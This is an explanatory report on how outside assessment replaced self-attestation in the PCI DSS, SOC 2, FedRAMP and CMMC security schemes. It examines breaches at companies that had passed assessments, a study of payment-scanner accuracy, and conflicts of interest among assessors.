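# What happened when security regimes replaced self-attestation with outside assessment

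## Self-attestation, outside assessment and what would count as better security

In information security, self-attestation is an organisation's own statement that it meets a security standard, which a customer or government agency accepts without an outside check. Outside assessment is an examination of that claim by a separate private firm or a government body. Businesses that hold card data, customer data or government data long vouched for their own security. Card companies, corporate customers and the US government have since brought in outside assessors, to very different degrees, under four main schemes: PCI DSS for payment card data, SOC 2 for companies that handle other companies' data, FedRAMP for cloud services sold to US federal agencies, and CMMC for US defence contractors. Whether these schemes improved security or mainly the paperwork is an open question that matters to the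 companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Their safety commitments have rested mostly on their own reports, and they began to accept outside auditors only in late 2026.

A security standard is a written list of requirements, and each safeguard on the list is called a control, such as encrypting backups or making staff log in with more than a password. US defence contractors work from NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. It has 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is government information that is sensitive but not secret.

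### One control, from claim to attack

One of the 110 requirements is that a company protect its systems when it dismisses or transfers someone, which mostly means closing that person's accounts.

As the Department of Defense (2024) explains in the rule that set up CMMC, a contractor scores itself against the whole list of controls and enters the total, out of 110, in a government database. An official who looks up the score sees only that total, not what the company claimed about old accounts.

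A company should have documents to support the number. The Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO) publishes a guide that splits the requirement into three objectives: the company has a policy or process for ending access, it ends access when people leave or move, and it keeps the system protected during transfers. A company that fails any one objective fails the requirement. A signed policy meets only the first objective.

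The payment card standard has almost the same control, and an assessor checks it. KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 8.1.3*, a page by an audit firm, says the assessor takes a sample of people who left within a certain period and looks for their names on the current local and remote access lists. WithPCI's *8.2.5 Access for terminated users is immediately revoked*, an unofficial copy of a more recent version of the standard, also has the assessor interview staff to confirm that leavers' smart cards and tokens were returned or no longer work. Comparing leavers with access lists is a decent test because different people keep the two records, but a sample can miss open accounts. If 200 people left last year and two of their accounts are still open, an assessor who draws 20 names at random will miss both accounts about 81% of the time.

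An attacker needs only one working account. *Threat Actor Leverages Compromised Account of Former Employee*, a February 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a break-in at a state government organisation that had not promptly disabled a departed administrator's account. The intruder probably found the password among credentials leaked in another breach, logged in through the organisation's remote-access system, and then seems to have obtained a second administrator's password from a server. Neither account required a second proof of identity. The queries that extracted lists of users and computers took 73 seconds. The organisation learned of the break-in only after the material appeared on a dark web marketplace. CISA found no sign that the intruder reached the cloud systems that held the sensitive data. A company with a signed policy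 and a clean sample of 20 names could have had the same kind of account open.

### Who checks, what they check, and when

NIST's *Conformity assessment* uses that term for a range of activities that includes a supplier's own declaration, testing, inspection and certification. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* distinguishes declaration, in which the supplier gives the assurance, from certification, in which a third party does.

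Self-assessment is hard to classify. The DoD CIO expects contractors who assess themselves to use the same criteria as an outside assessor, and some surely do so carefully. But the result is still self-attestation if nobody outside the contractor checks it before the government accepts it.

Here, "assessor" means whoever does the outside check, though each scheme has its own term: a QSA for payment cards, a CPA firm (certified public accountants) for SOC 2, a 3PAO for FedRAMP and a C3PAO for CMMC. Firms usually need accreditation before they can act as assessors, which means approval from a body that checks their competence and independence. Someone, usually a government agency, may also vouch for the accreditation programme itself; StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment* calls this "recognition". Approving a firm does not guarantee any particular report it writes. Testing a report requires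 a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something the assessor has already reported.

Every assessment also has a scope, the systems and period that it covers. A defence contractor can seek certification for its entire network or for one isolated part of it. If the departed administrator's account gives access to a system outside that part, the assessor will not find it, and the certificate will still be accurate about the part it covers.

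A point-in-time assessment can establish the state of the controls on the days of the visit, but not in the months after. A CMMC certificate from an outside assessment lasts three years, and for most of that time the system relies on the contractor's own word, which it gives in a yearly affirmation that it still complies.

### Why an outsider might help

The obvious reason for outside assessment is to detect false self-reports. Eric Rockwell, who runs a CMMC assessment firm, said in *CMMC*, a trade-press article (Alspach, 2026), that under the old system "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". The Cyber AB, the accreditation body for CMMC, says self-attestation has failed among defence contractors and sees no substitute for third-party verification. Both would lose a good deal if outside assessment ended, so their claims are weaker evidence than an independent measurement would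 be. But the Department of Defense, which earns no assessment fees, also said it announced CMMC in 2019 because it wanted to move away from "self-attestation".

A company can report a false score without lying. Its IT manager may sincerely but mistakenly believe that the personnel office passes on the name of everyone who leaves. According to the DoD CIO's guide, interviews are evidence of what staff believe, and only testing demonstrates "what has or has not been done". An experienced outsider knows to ask for the personnel office's list of leavers and compare it with the list of live accounts, but a small company may have nobody who would think to do this.

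Any deterrent effect would come before the assessor arrives. A company that expects an assessor to check a sample of its former employees has a reason to close their accounts. But the company usually knows when the assessor is coming. Planning and scheduling for the government's own assessments of contractors typically start three to six months ahead, which leaves plenty of time to fix problems beforehand, and the visit does nothing to stop them from recurring.

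NIST SP 800-171 has no explicit time limit for fixing a security gap, so a contractor could write a plan to fix one and leave the plan open. Under the CMMC rule, a contractor that scores at least 80% of the available points can get a conditional pass if the rule allows the missing items to be fixed later. The pass expires unless the contractor fixes them and passes a second assessment within 180 days. This deadline also applies to contractors who assess themselves, so a government can set one without requiring outside assessment. With outside assessment, someone other than the contractor decides whether the contractor met the deadline.

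### Why an outsider might not help

The organization being assessed usually pays the assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that cloud providers contract with the assessors to spare taxpayers the cost. Defence contractors can shop for an assessor on an online marketplace. An assessor who finds a lot of problems may lose the next job to one who finds fewer. A randomized trial has tested what happens when auditors' pay no longer depends on the client.

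The worry is greatest when the client wants the report more than the findings. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* collects complaints from accountants about cut-price SOC 2 work. Terry O'Brien of the assessment firm Schellman describes reports that are identical apart from the client's logo. Others describe intense fee pressure and rushed examiners who take the client's word when they should run a test. These critics compete with the cheaper firms, and the software vendors that send clients to those firms say their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Still, the complaints are plausible, because a company that needs a SOC 2 report to satisfy a contract has no commercial use for a long list of faults.

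The DoD CIO writes that most assessment objectives will require testing, but also lets assessors consider cost when choosing their methods. Reading a policy costs less than testing a network. An assessor under time pressure will tend to rely on documents, and clients will learn to produce good ones.

Finally, a standard can fall out of date, and a company can meet every requirement in it and still fall to an attack that none of them covers. In September 2026, CMMC still used Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which dates from February 2020. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, pointed that month to the threat from advanced AI and wanted a more dynamic scheme that relied less on point-in-time assessments.

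### Three meanings of "better"

Suppose a contractor reports a score of 110 and an assessor then finds that the true score is 70. The contractor's network hasn't changed, but the government now has a more accurate score and can move its data elsewhere or demand repairs. If the contractor then closes its gaps, it will have more controls in place. That reduces theft only if those controls stop the attacks the contractor actually faces.

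"Security improved" can mean more accurate reports, more controls in place, or fewer and smaller breaches, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. A back-check measures the accuracy of reports directly. Measuring controls is harder, because someone has to assess the same organisations repeatedly, by the same method, and check whether the controls stay in place outside the weeks around each visit. Breaches are the outcome people ultimately care about, but they are by far the hardest to study.

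The benefit of outside assessment is hard to measure partly because serious breaches are rare for any one organisation. Suppose 2% of unassessed contractors suffer one in a given year, and outside assessment cuts that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 assessed and 2,300 unassessed contractors for a year. The Department of Defense expected assessors to complete 135 CMMC certifications in the first year and 673 in the second, so even a very large benefit would probably have gone undetected for years.

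Organisations also fail to notice breaches, or notice them and keep quiet. The state organisation in CISA's case did not know its data was on sale until someone else pointed it out. Good controls include good logging, which helps a company catch intrusions it would once have missed, so a scheme that works could easily produce a rise in recorded breaches.

The deepest problem is selection effects. Assessed and unassessed organisations differed before the assessment, and those differences can be mistaken for its result. They can make assessment look better or worse than it is. A company that pays for a thorough SOC 2 examination probably looked after its data already, so it would have had fewer breaches anyway. But the government's own assessors prioritise contractors partly by which ones support critical military programmes and where there have been threats or incidents. Those companies attract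 more attacks, so a simple comparison would make the assessment look harmful.

Companies dropping out can also make the results misleading. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), from the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department), complains that the cost of CMMC is driving companies out of defence work. If the companies that leave have the weakest security, the average among those that stay will rise even if none of them improved. Random assignment would solve most of this. Comparing the same organisation before and after its first assessment also helps, though the result will include the effects of anything else that changed in those years.

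### How far each scheme made the switch

The four schemes are also poorer experiments than they look, because none of them simply swapped self-attestation for outside assessment.

PCI DSS came closest to replacing self-attestation for large merchants, which have to bring in an assessor. Most merchants are smaller, and they kept filling in their own questionnaires.

Customers require SOC 2 reports by contract, and no law requires them, so the companies that get one are those whose customers insisted. SOC 2 therefore has the most obvious selection effect of all the schemes.

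FedRAMP's shared assessment of cloud services mostly replaced duplicate reviews that federal agencies had each done for their own use. Those reviews were also outside assessments, so any improvement under FedRAMP provides little evidence about what happens when outside assessment replaces self-attestation.

CMMC had the clearest aim of ending self-attestation, but its general third-party stage, due on 10 November 2026, never began. The Department of War suspended it on 13 July, citing cost and bureaucracy. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that a companion memo orders officials to remove third-party requirements from new solicitations and, at the next opportunity, from existing contracts. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms by late October. During the suspension, contractors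 continue to score themselves, and government assessors check a selected few.

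## Payment cards: PCI DSS assessors and the breaches that followed

The card industry has used outside assessors since at least 2005, and several companies have passed an assessment and then lost millions of card numbers. The industry's rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), has 12 main requirements, which range from firewalls to staff policies. According to *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to manage the standard.

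The council writes the standard and approves the assessors, but leaves enforcement to the card brands, which work through banks. A shop that wants to take cards needs an account with an acquirer, the bank that collects card payments for it, and the acquirer makes compliance a condition of the account. No US federal law requires any of this. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) found a few state laws that mention the standard, but no direct legal penalty for lying on the compliance questionnaire. Any penalty comes after a breach, when a card brand can fine the merchant for non-compliance.

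### Who fills in a form and who gets a visit

The cheapest of the three checks is the questionnaire, which the merchant fills in about itself. The second is a remote scan, in which an Approved Scanning Vendor uses software to probe the merchant's website for known flaws. The most expensive is an on-site assessment, normally by a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA), who inspects systems and interviews staff.

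Rahaman and colleagues describe quarterly scans for merchants of every size. The other requirements depend on how many card transactions a merchant handles. The table follows Mastercard's *Revised PCI DSS Compliance Requirements for L2 Merchants* (2021) for Levels 1 and 2, Rahaman and colleagues for Level 3, and Mastercard's *Guidance for Level 4 Merchant Risk Management Program* for Level 4, the smallest merchants.

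| Level | Transactions a year | How the merchant shows that it complies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Annual full assessment by a QSA or a trained employee |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Annual questionnaire, with help from a QSA or trained employee if it sells online or has a complex set-up |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million | Questionnaire, with no on-site assessment |
| 4 | Up to 20,000 online and up to 1 million in person | Must comply, but Mastercard does not require the bank to validate it |

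Even at Level 1, Mastercard accepts an assessment by the merchant's own employee, provided the council has approved that employee. This is much weaker than the compulsory outside audit that PCI DSS is usually described as. Mastercard's (2024) rules are weaker still for banks, which must comply with the standard but don't have to prove that they do.

Concentrating outside assessments on the largest merchants makes some sense. In September 2009 Visa estimated that 352 Level 1 merchants in the US generated half of its transactions, and that 895 Level 2 merchants generated another 13%. The country had more than 7 million merchants that took cards. A few hundred assessments a year could cover half the transactions, but almost all merchants would still be assessing themselves.

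The questionnaire gives a bank few answers it can check. Rahaman and colleagues reviewed the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version for merchants. They classed 271 as being about company policies or the capabilities of applications, which no outside scan could verify. A scanner could check 31 of the other 69, so the bank has to rely on the merchant's own answers to the remaining 309 questions.

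### Mastercard's retreat

In June 2009 Mastercard tried to end self-assessment for mid-sized merchants. These Level 2 merchants would need an on-site assessment by a Qualified Security Assessor (QSA) by the end of 2010. American Banker reports that Mastercard presented the change as a way to get the standard applied consistently.

The merchants complained, with some justification. Security experts put the cost at $100,000 to $1 million per merchant, Visa still let merchants of the same size assess themselves, and many observers doubted that there were enough QSAs to meet demand. Digital Transactions' *Six Months Later, MasterCard Softens a Controversial PCI Rule* reports that in December Mastercard moved the deadline to June 2011 and let Level 2 merchants go on assessing themselves, as long as the staff who did it took the council's training and passed its accreditation programme every year.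 Branden Williams, a security consultant at RSA, thought moving the deadline would teach merchants not to take deadlines seriously.

In March 2021 Mastercard loosened the rule again. Level 2 merchants with simple set-ups, such as standalone terminals that store no card data electronically, no longer need even the trained employee.

Training should help merchants that misread the questions. It will do much less about merchants that would rather not know the answers, and they were the better reason to require an outside assessor. The original rule would also have let researchers compare merchants just above a million transactions, which would have had an assessor, with otherwise similar merchants just below, which would not. But with only 895 Level 2 merchants in the US, serious breaches would probably have been too rare to show a difference.

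### Companies that passed and then lost the data

Heartland Payment Systems processed card payments for more than 250,000 clients. Thieves got into its corporate network by SQL injection, which means entering database commands into a web form so poorly written that it runs them. The form's code was eight years old. Cheney dates the attack to late 2007, while insurers who later sued the assessor date it to 24 July 2007. The intruders took almost six months to get from the corporate network to the separate network that processed payments. They installed a "sniffer" there, a program that copies data as it passes through. The breach exposed about 130 million card accounts.

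Heartland passed its assessment in April 2008, according to the Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014). Whichever date for the attack is correct, the intruders were already in the corporate network when the assessor, Trustwave, gave Heartland a clean report. QSAs had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was in the web form, so this was not the first chance to catch it.

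A control required by PCI DSS would probably have stopped the theft at the first step. The standard covers SQL injection, so a company that met it in full, across every connected system, should not have had the vulnerable web form. Its requirement to encrypt card data crossing open, public networks did not cover the last step, because the thieves copied the data inside Heartland's own network. They also got past several antivirus products.

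Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, told the Star Tribune that the assessors had overlooked an entire data centre. Although he had reason to blame them, he also said he didn't think a properly done assessment would have prevented the breach.

Visa ran its own investigation and found multiple violations of the standard. Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach* reports that two insurers, which had paid $30 million in claims, sued Trustwave for malpractice in June 2018. Trustwave answered that the claim was far too late, that it had never managed Heartland's security, and that Heartland itself had never blamed it. iTnews' *Trustwave sued for $40m over Heartland PCI-DSS checks* reports that, besides the annual assessment, Trustwave ran monthly scans and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. The insurers alleged that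 Trustwave missed both the original intrusion and the malware that followed in May 2008.

In the meantime Trustwave kept its customers. At the end of September 2013 it certified the retailer Target as compliant. Within weeks thieves had installed malware on Target's network, and they stole the details of 40 million cards. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the loss to insecure practices inside the company's internal networks. An external scan can't detect much of that, but an on-site QSA is supposed to look for it, so the breach is stronger evidence against on-site assessment than one through a forgotten web page would have been. Controls can lapse in a few weeks, but a large retailer's internal network is unlikely to go from sound to insecure that quickly, so the weaknesses were probably there when Trustwave assessed it.

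The card processor RBS WorldPay had a similar experience. Trustwave passed it in July 2008, and about three months later a gang made more than 15,000 fraudulent cash-machine transactions, worth over $9.4 million, in 12 hours. WorldPay's general counsel called the assessment "a little less than stellar" and said the company hadn't used Trustwave again.

Assessors might also have helped by passing on news of attacks. The retailer Hannaford Brothers had announced a breach in early 2008 in which thieves also took card data in transit, and Carr thought the whole industry should have understood the technique within weeks. He suspected that client confidentiality and competition among the 100 or so QSA firms kept assessors from sharing what they learned.

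The Star Tribune counted at least six companies besides Target that suffered breaches after a clean Trustwave review. In one case, thieves took information about medical groups' patients from a cloud provider called Hosting.com. But Trustwave was the largest assessor and had done thousands of assessments, most of them with no known trouble afterwards. Telling whether its clients did worse than other firms' clients would require knowing who assessed whom, and Visa and Mastercard keep the merchant lists secret.

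A former Trustwave assessor gave some direct evidence of haste. He told the newspaper that he did about one assessment a week, and that someone on a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year by turning out as many reports as possible. His account is only suggestive, because he spoke anonymously and still worked in the same business, but an overlooked data centre is the sort of mistake a rushed assessor would make.

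### Was any breached company really compliant?

The industry replies that companies like Heartland and Target weren't compliant when thieves broke in, even though they had been certified. Target said in government filings that it would probably be found non-compliant despite passing its assessment in September, because companies that suffer breaches almost always are.

Verizon both assesses companies and investigates breaches. Information Security Buzz reports that, according to Verizon's 2017 study, none of the companies whose card breaches it had investigated was fully compliant with PCI DSS at the time.

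Part of this is circular, because if every successful attack proves non-compliance, no breach could ever count against the standard. Compliance means meeting every applicable requirement, so one lapse is enough to lose it. An investigator who already knows how the thieves got in can usually find a requirement that the company broke. At Heartland, the flaw that let the thieves in was itself a violation. The card brands also have an interest in the investigator's conclusion, since they can fine a non-compliant merchant.

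The finding that no breached company was compliant is very weak evidence of a link between compliance and breaches when hardly any company is compliant. In 2016, 55.4% of the companies that Verizon assessed were fully compliant at a check between annual assessments. In 2023, the figure was 14.3%. If compliance had nothing to do with breaches, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be about 1 in 3,200 at the 2016 rate and about 1 in 5 at the 2023 rate.

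Verizon's comparison of breached and unbreached companies is better evidence because it covers each requirement separately and doesn't depend on a perfect score. The 2017 study found lower compliance among the breached companies on 10 of the 12 requirements. Violino (2015) reports that Verizon had seen the same general pattern for several years. In the 2018 edition, according to eWeek, only 8.4% of companies with a confirmed card breach had Requirement 10 (tracking and monitoring access) in place. Among the companies that Verizon assessed routinely in 2023, 60.3% met it in full.

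Those two percentages come from different years and different kinds of inspection. An investigator who has just learned that intruders went unnoticed for months will also be quick to fail the company on monitoring, and companies that keep good logs probably do other things well too. Even so, the controls probably help, because it would take a great deal of bias to produce a gap that size, and a company that watches its logs can throw intruders out sooner.

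The claim that breached companies were non-compliant defends the standard but not the assessors. Heartland, Target and WorldPay had all passed an assessment within months of the theft. If all three were non-compliant, either the assessors were wrong or their findings became outdated almost immediately. In both cases, the assessment gave little assurance to a bank that relied on it.

### What happens between assessments

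Some companies have an interim check several months before their annual assessment. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* records how many of them still met every requirement at that check. Nearly all had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures indicate how quickly companies fall out of compliance. The table gives these figures and the "control gap", the average share of required controls that were missing.

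| Year | Fully compliant at interim check | Control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Full compliance fell sharply over the period, even though the average company went from missing about one control in 15 to missing about one in 22. A company that lets a single control lapse counts as a failure in the first column but barely changes the average in the second. Which column matters more depends on the control, since a single weakness can be enough for a breach, as it was at Heartland, where the thieves needed only one bad web form.

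The 2023 figure deserves some suspicion. Verizon thinks that preparing for a new version of the standard left companies less time to maintain their controls. It also warns that its 2021 data were thin. The samples look small in other years too. The 2023 percentages for the 12 requirements all fit a sample of 63 companies, and the comparable 2022 percentages fit a sample of 34. If those were the sample sizes, the drop from 32.4% to 14.3% was from 11 of 34 companies to 9 of 63. The companies are also Verizon's own clients, and Verizon sells help with compliance.

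Still, the share of companies that kept everything in place never rose much above half. They most often failed to maintain Requirement 11, which calls for regular testing of systems and networks. Only 47.6% met it in full in 2023.

The detailed scores also bear on whether assessment produces security or paperwork, because more companies had written policies than had carried them out. In 2023, 96.9% had their documented firewall policies in order, but only 76.9% had fully implemented the firewall and router configurations. For manufacturers' default settings, 96.9% had the policies and procedures, and 87.7% had changed the defaults and disabled unnecessary accounts. In that part of the standard, companies did worst on keeping an inventory of their systems, where 25.4% of the controls were missing, and an assessor who works from an incomplete inventory could easily miss a data centre.

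A policy document doesn't decay the way a configuration does, and it has fewer parts that can fail, so some difference is to be expected even at a conscientious company. The pattern also doesn't hold in the section on stored card data, where companies were missing 4.6% of the documentation controls but only 1.7% of the controls that make stored card numbers unreadable.

### The deliberately flawed shop

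In 2019, Rahaman and colleagues tested the checkers directly, which none of the evidence above does. They built an online shop with known flaws and paid scanning companies to certify it. Their study is a back-check in the strict sense because the researchers knew the flaws before the scanners reported.

The shop, BuggyCart, ran on ordinary e-commerce software and had 35 planted flaws. Six of them, such as card numbers stored without encryption, were invisible from outside. A scanner could in principle find the other 29, and the rules required the merchant to fix 26 of those. The researchers tested six scanning services, four with the council's approval and two without, at prices from about $235 to $2,995 a year. They ran a scan with every flaw present, fixed only what the scanning service required, and scanned again until the shop passed. Then they counted the remaining flaws.

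| Scanner | Council-approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 (same software) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None detected that it sent login details over an unencrypted connection, and none found either of the two planted SQL injection flaws, the type of weakness that had let thieves into Heartland more than a decade earlier. They missed these flaws even though each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. SQL injection flaws are hard to find from outside, and four general-purpose website scanners did little better. One of them found one of the two flaws, and the other three found neither.

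All six scanners noticed that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, so difficulty doesn't excuse those that let it pass. Under the council's guidelines, this flaw should mean automatic failure, but only two scanners made the researchers fix it. The other four listed it as a minor issue and certified the shop. In all, five of the six passed the shop despite finding a disqualifying flaw, and a merchant who only wanted to pass would have no reason to object.

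The researchers then tested 1,203 real shops that took card payments, using 17 tests gentle enough to run on a live site, and found at least one must-fix flaw at 86% of them. That figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because the researchers rated the most common flaw, found at 63% of the shops, as medium severity. It was a missing integrity check on scripts, which meant the site couldn't tell if someone had tampered with code it loaded from elsewhere. The share of shops with a high-severity flaw was still substantial, between 14% and 28%, depending on how much the flaws overlapped.

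The most popular sites had must-fix flaws in 82% of cases, compared with 95% for the least popular. Large merchants are the ones that get on-site assessments, but they also have larger security teams, so little of the difference can be attributed to the assessors.

The researchers assumed that most of these shops had passed a scan, since banks are supposed to require one, but they couldn't confirm it. Some shops may have passed a poor scan, and others may have had a bank that never looked at the report. The study had no comparison group of unscanned shops, so it can't show whether scanning helped. The experiment tested only six scanners, a small sample, and included no on-site assessments, so it provides no evidence about QSAs. It does establish that a site could be certified by these scanners and still have flaws that their own rules should have caught.

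### Who disciplines the assessors

To get on the council's list, a scanning company must pay a fee and find flaws on a test site. The four approved scanners had presumably done that, but they performed poorly on a site they hadn't seen. When Rahaman and colleagues shared their results, a member of the council told them that the council constantly updates its test sites to stop scanners from gaming them, and that it routinely warns or removes scanners based on customer feedback. Customers are an odd source to rely on for this, because a merchant will complain about a scanner that fails it unfairly but is unlikely to report one that passed it too easily.

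The council publishes a list of on-site assessor firms in remediation, meaning that they have to improve their work. Trustwave wasn't on it in April 2014, a few months after the Target breach. The council wouldn't tell the Star Tribune whether anyone had complained about Trustwave or whether it had been on the list before. Its spokesman said that "compliance does not equal security" and described the standard as a floor. That may be a fair description of the standard, but it doesn't address whether Trustwave had properly checked that the standard was met.

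Lawsuits put only limited pressure on assessors because most of their contracts cap their liability. Ten years after the Heartland breach, the insurers sued to try to get round such caps.

In March 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) ordered nine assessment firms, including PricewaterhouseCoopers, Mandiant and Verizon, to explain how they worked, how they dealt with the companies they assessed, and what else they sold, and to provide copies of sample assessments. Surprisingly, Trustwave was not among the nine. Ropes & Gray (2016), a law firm, read the level of detail in the order as a sign of more than passing interest and warned clients that stricter and more expensive certification might follow.

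One of the FTC's questions bore directly on the "compliant until breached" dispute. According to Pindrop, a security company that quotes the order, the FTC asked how many of each firm's clients had suffered a breach in the year after an assessment, and whether anyone later determined that those clients were non-compliant. The FTC also asked how many companies each firm had failed each year. The Trustwave cases lack these figures, which someone could use to check whether a firm that fails more of its clients has fewer breaches among those it passes.

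### Version 4.0, chip cards and tokens

The standard has changed a good deal since the Target breach. Verizon (2023) counted 64 new requirements in PCI DSS 4.0 and called it the largest change since 2004. The old version expired in March 2024, and companies had until 31 March 2025 to meet the new requirements in full. Merchants must now keep an inventory of the scripts that run on their payment pages and authorise each one, because thieves plant code in those scripts that copies card details as customers type them. This requirement addresses the most common must-fix flaw in the 2019 survey of shops.

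Version 4.0 also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose. Verizon says that under the old version many companies took a "fire and forget" approach, installing a control and never testing how well it worked. It is not known whether the new wording changes that. Verizon thought it was too early to tell in 2024, and its figures, which stop at 2023, cover only the old version.

Changes in card fraud can't settle whether assessments work, because card technology changed at the same time. Heartland's thieves took magnetic-stripe data, which is enough to make a working copy of a card. Chip cards are much harder to clone, so their arrival could reduce counterfeit fraud in shops even if processors' security stayed lax.

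Chips do little to protect online purchases. Tokenization helps there by replacing the card number with a temporary stand-in, though thieves can still steal the real number when a customer first enters it at a badly secured shop. Rahaman and colleagues cite an estimate that thieves compromised 60 million US payment cards in 2018, when chip cards were already in use nationwide. Neither that figure nor a fall in counterfeiting would show whether assessments worked.

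After passing several assessments and suffering one enormous breach, Heartland considered chips, tokenization and end-to-end encryption, which scrambles card data for its whole journey. It chose encryption as the best fit for its risks. All three make stolen data less useful, so they can limit the damage even when an assessor misses something.

Assessment may have helped to spread technology that keeps card data out of merchants' systems. Under Mastercard's 2021 rules, a mid-sized merchant that takes all its payments through approved encrypted terminals can assess itself without a QSA or a trained employee. Not holding card data is the cheapest way to deal with assessment, and some merchants have surely stopped holding it for that reason, though how many is unknown. Their security would have improved, but the improvement wouldn't appear in any assessor's report.

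## SOC 2: audits that customers demand

A company that wants a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report writes its own list of controls, whereas PCI DSS gives every merchant the same list. An accounting firm then gives an opinion on whether the company's controls are good enough. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, runs the SOC scheme, which the Journal of Accountancy dates to 2011. Typical clients are cloud providers and payroll processors.

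The accountants judge the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add others. The criteria describe results and leave the method to the company. One calls for removing a user's credentials once that person should no longer have access, but sets no deadline. A company could promise to close departing employees' accounts within a day or within a week, and get a clean report either way if its accountants think the promise is adequate and the company keeps it.

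This flexibility makes sense because a payroll processor and a design software company face different risks. But two companies with clean reports may have very different levels of security. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants never use the word "compliance" in a SOC 2 examination, though the companies that sell SOC 2 software use it constantly.

There are two types of SOC 2 report. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date, so a company can get one for a control that it introduced the week before. Type 2 also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The accountant can pick an employee who left in March and check when that person's account was closed, which is an advantage over a point-in-time assessment. Neither type gives assurance about what happens after the date or period it covers.

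### Why buyers ask for it

No US law requires a SOC 2 report, but state law limits who can sign one. In Texas, for example, accountants can provide this kind of service only through a firm licensed by the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy. A software company without a licence can prepare a client for the examination, but a licensed firm has to give the opinion.

The main pressure to get a SOC 2 audit comes from customers. At New York Tech Week in June 2026, Scytale, which sells compliance software, hired billboards and a truck with an LED screen to warn founders that "your prospect just asked for SOC 2, and you don't have it" (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing*). Scytale presumably expected many founders to recognise the situation, though advertisers tend to exaggerate the problems they solve.

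A SOC 2 report saves work for both suppliers and customers. A bank with 300 software suppliers can't inspect them all, and a supplier with 300 customers can give them all the same report instead of undergoing a separate inspection for each. But the supplier chooses and pays the accountants, as cloud companies do under FedRAMP, and the bank that relies on the report has no say in how thorough the audit is.

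### One control test, with invented numbers

Suppose one of a payroll company's controls is to disable a departing employee's accounts within one working day, and its Type 2 report covers a full year. The accountant starts with the population, the personnel office's list of the 120 people who left that year. She checks the list against salary records, because anyone missing from it can't be in her sample. Then she picks 25 names at random and compares each person's last day with when the system disabled the account. The company closed 24 of the accounts on time but left the other, an engineer's, open for nine days.

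The late account is an exception, and the accountant has to record it in the part of the report that lists every test and its result. It need not change her opinion, which is about whether the company met the criteria, so she looks at what other controls kept former employees out. The company reviews all its accounts every month, and that review caught the engineer's account. The logs show that nobody used it in the meantime. She decides that the company met the criterion and gives an unqualified opinion, commonly called a clean report. If she had found six late accounts and no monthly review, she would probably have given a qualified opinion, meaning that the controls were adequate except in a respect she describes.

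One late account in a sample of 25 suggests that about five of the year's 120 accounts stayed open too long. The true number could be much higher, though. If it were 19, a sample of 25 would still include no more than one of them about 5.5% of the time.

A customer who reads the full report can see the exception and ask about it. But many people never see the full report, because the AICPA restricts it to readers who know enough about the system to understand it. The public version, SOC 3, leaves out the individual tests and their results. *Understanding SOC 3 Reports*, by the accounting firm Sensiba, describes it as a summary of a Type 2 report.

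A buyer who sees only a SOC 2 badge on a website can't tell whether the report is Type 1 or Type 2, when the period ended, who signed it, or whether it covers the product on offer. The buyer also doesn't see the list of things customers must do themselves. The payroll company may assume that each customer will tell it when one of the customer's administrators leaves. A customer who doesn't know that could leave a former administrator's account open for years, and the payroll company's report would still be clean.

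### Fast reports and the firms that sign them

Dozens of software vendors now help companies get through SOC 2. Their tools can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, which is an improvement on a folder of screenshots. The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy in February 2026 accepted the automation but objected to vendors that promise a result within weeks or even hours, and to the business arrangements behind those promises.

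Some vendors have built networks of accounting firms that sign reports for the customers they refer. These firms are often small, and some have overseas operations. Marketing for these referrals sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

Referrals make the usual conflict of interest worse, because an accountant who is strict with a referred client may lose both that client and the vendor's future referrals. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a firm's independence comes into question if it agrees to unrealistic deadlines, or if the vendor promises clients a favourable outcome. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that accountants can be liable for a third party's false claims about their work if they endorse those claims.

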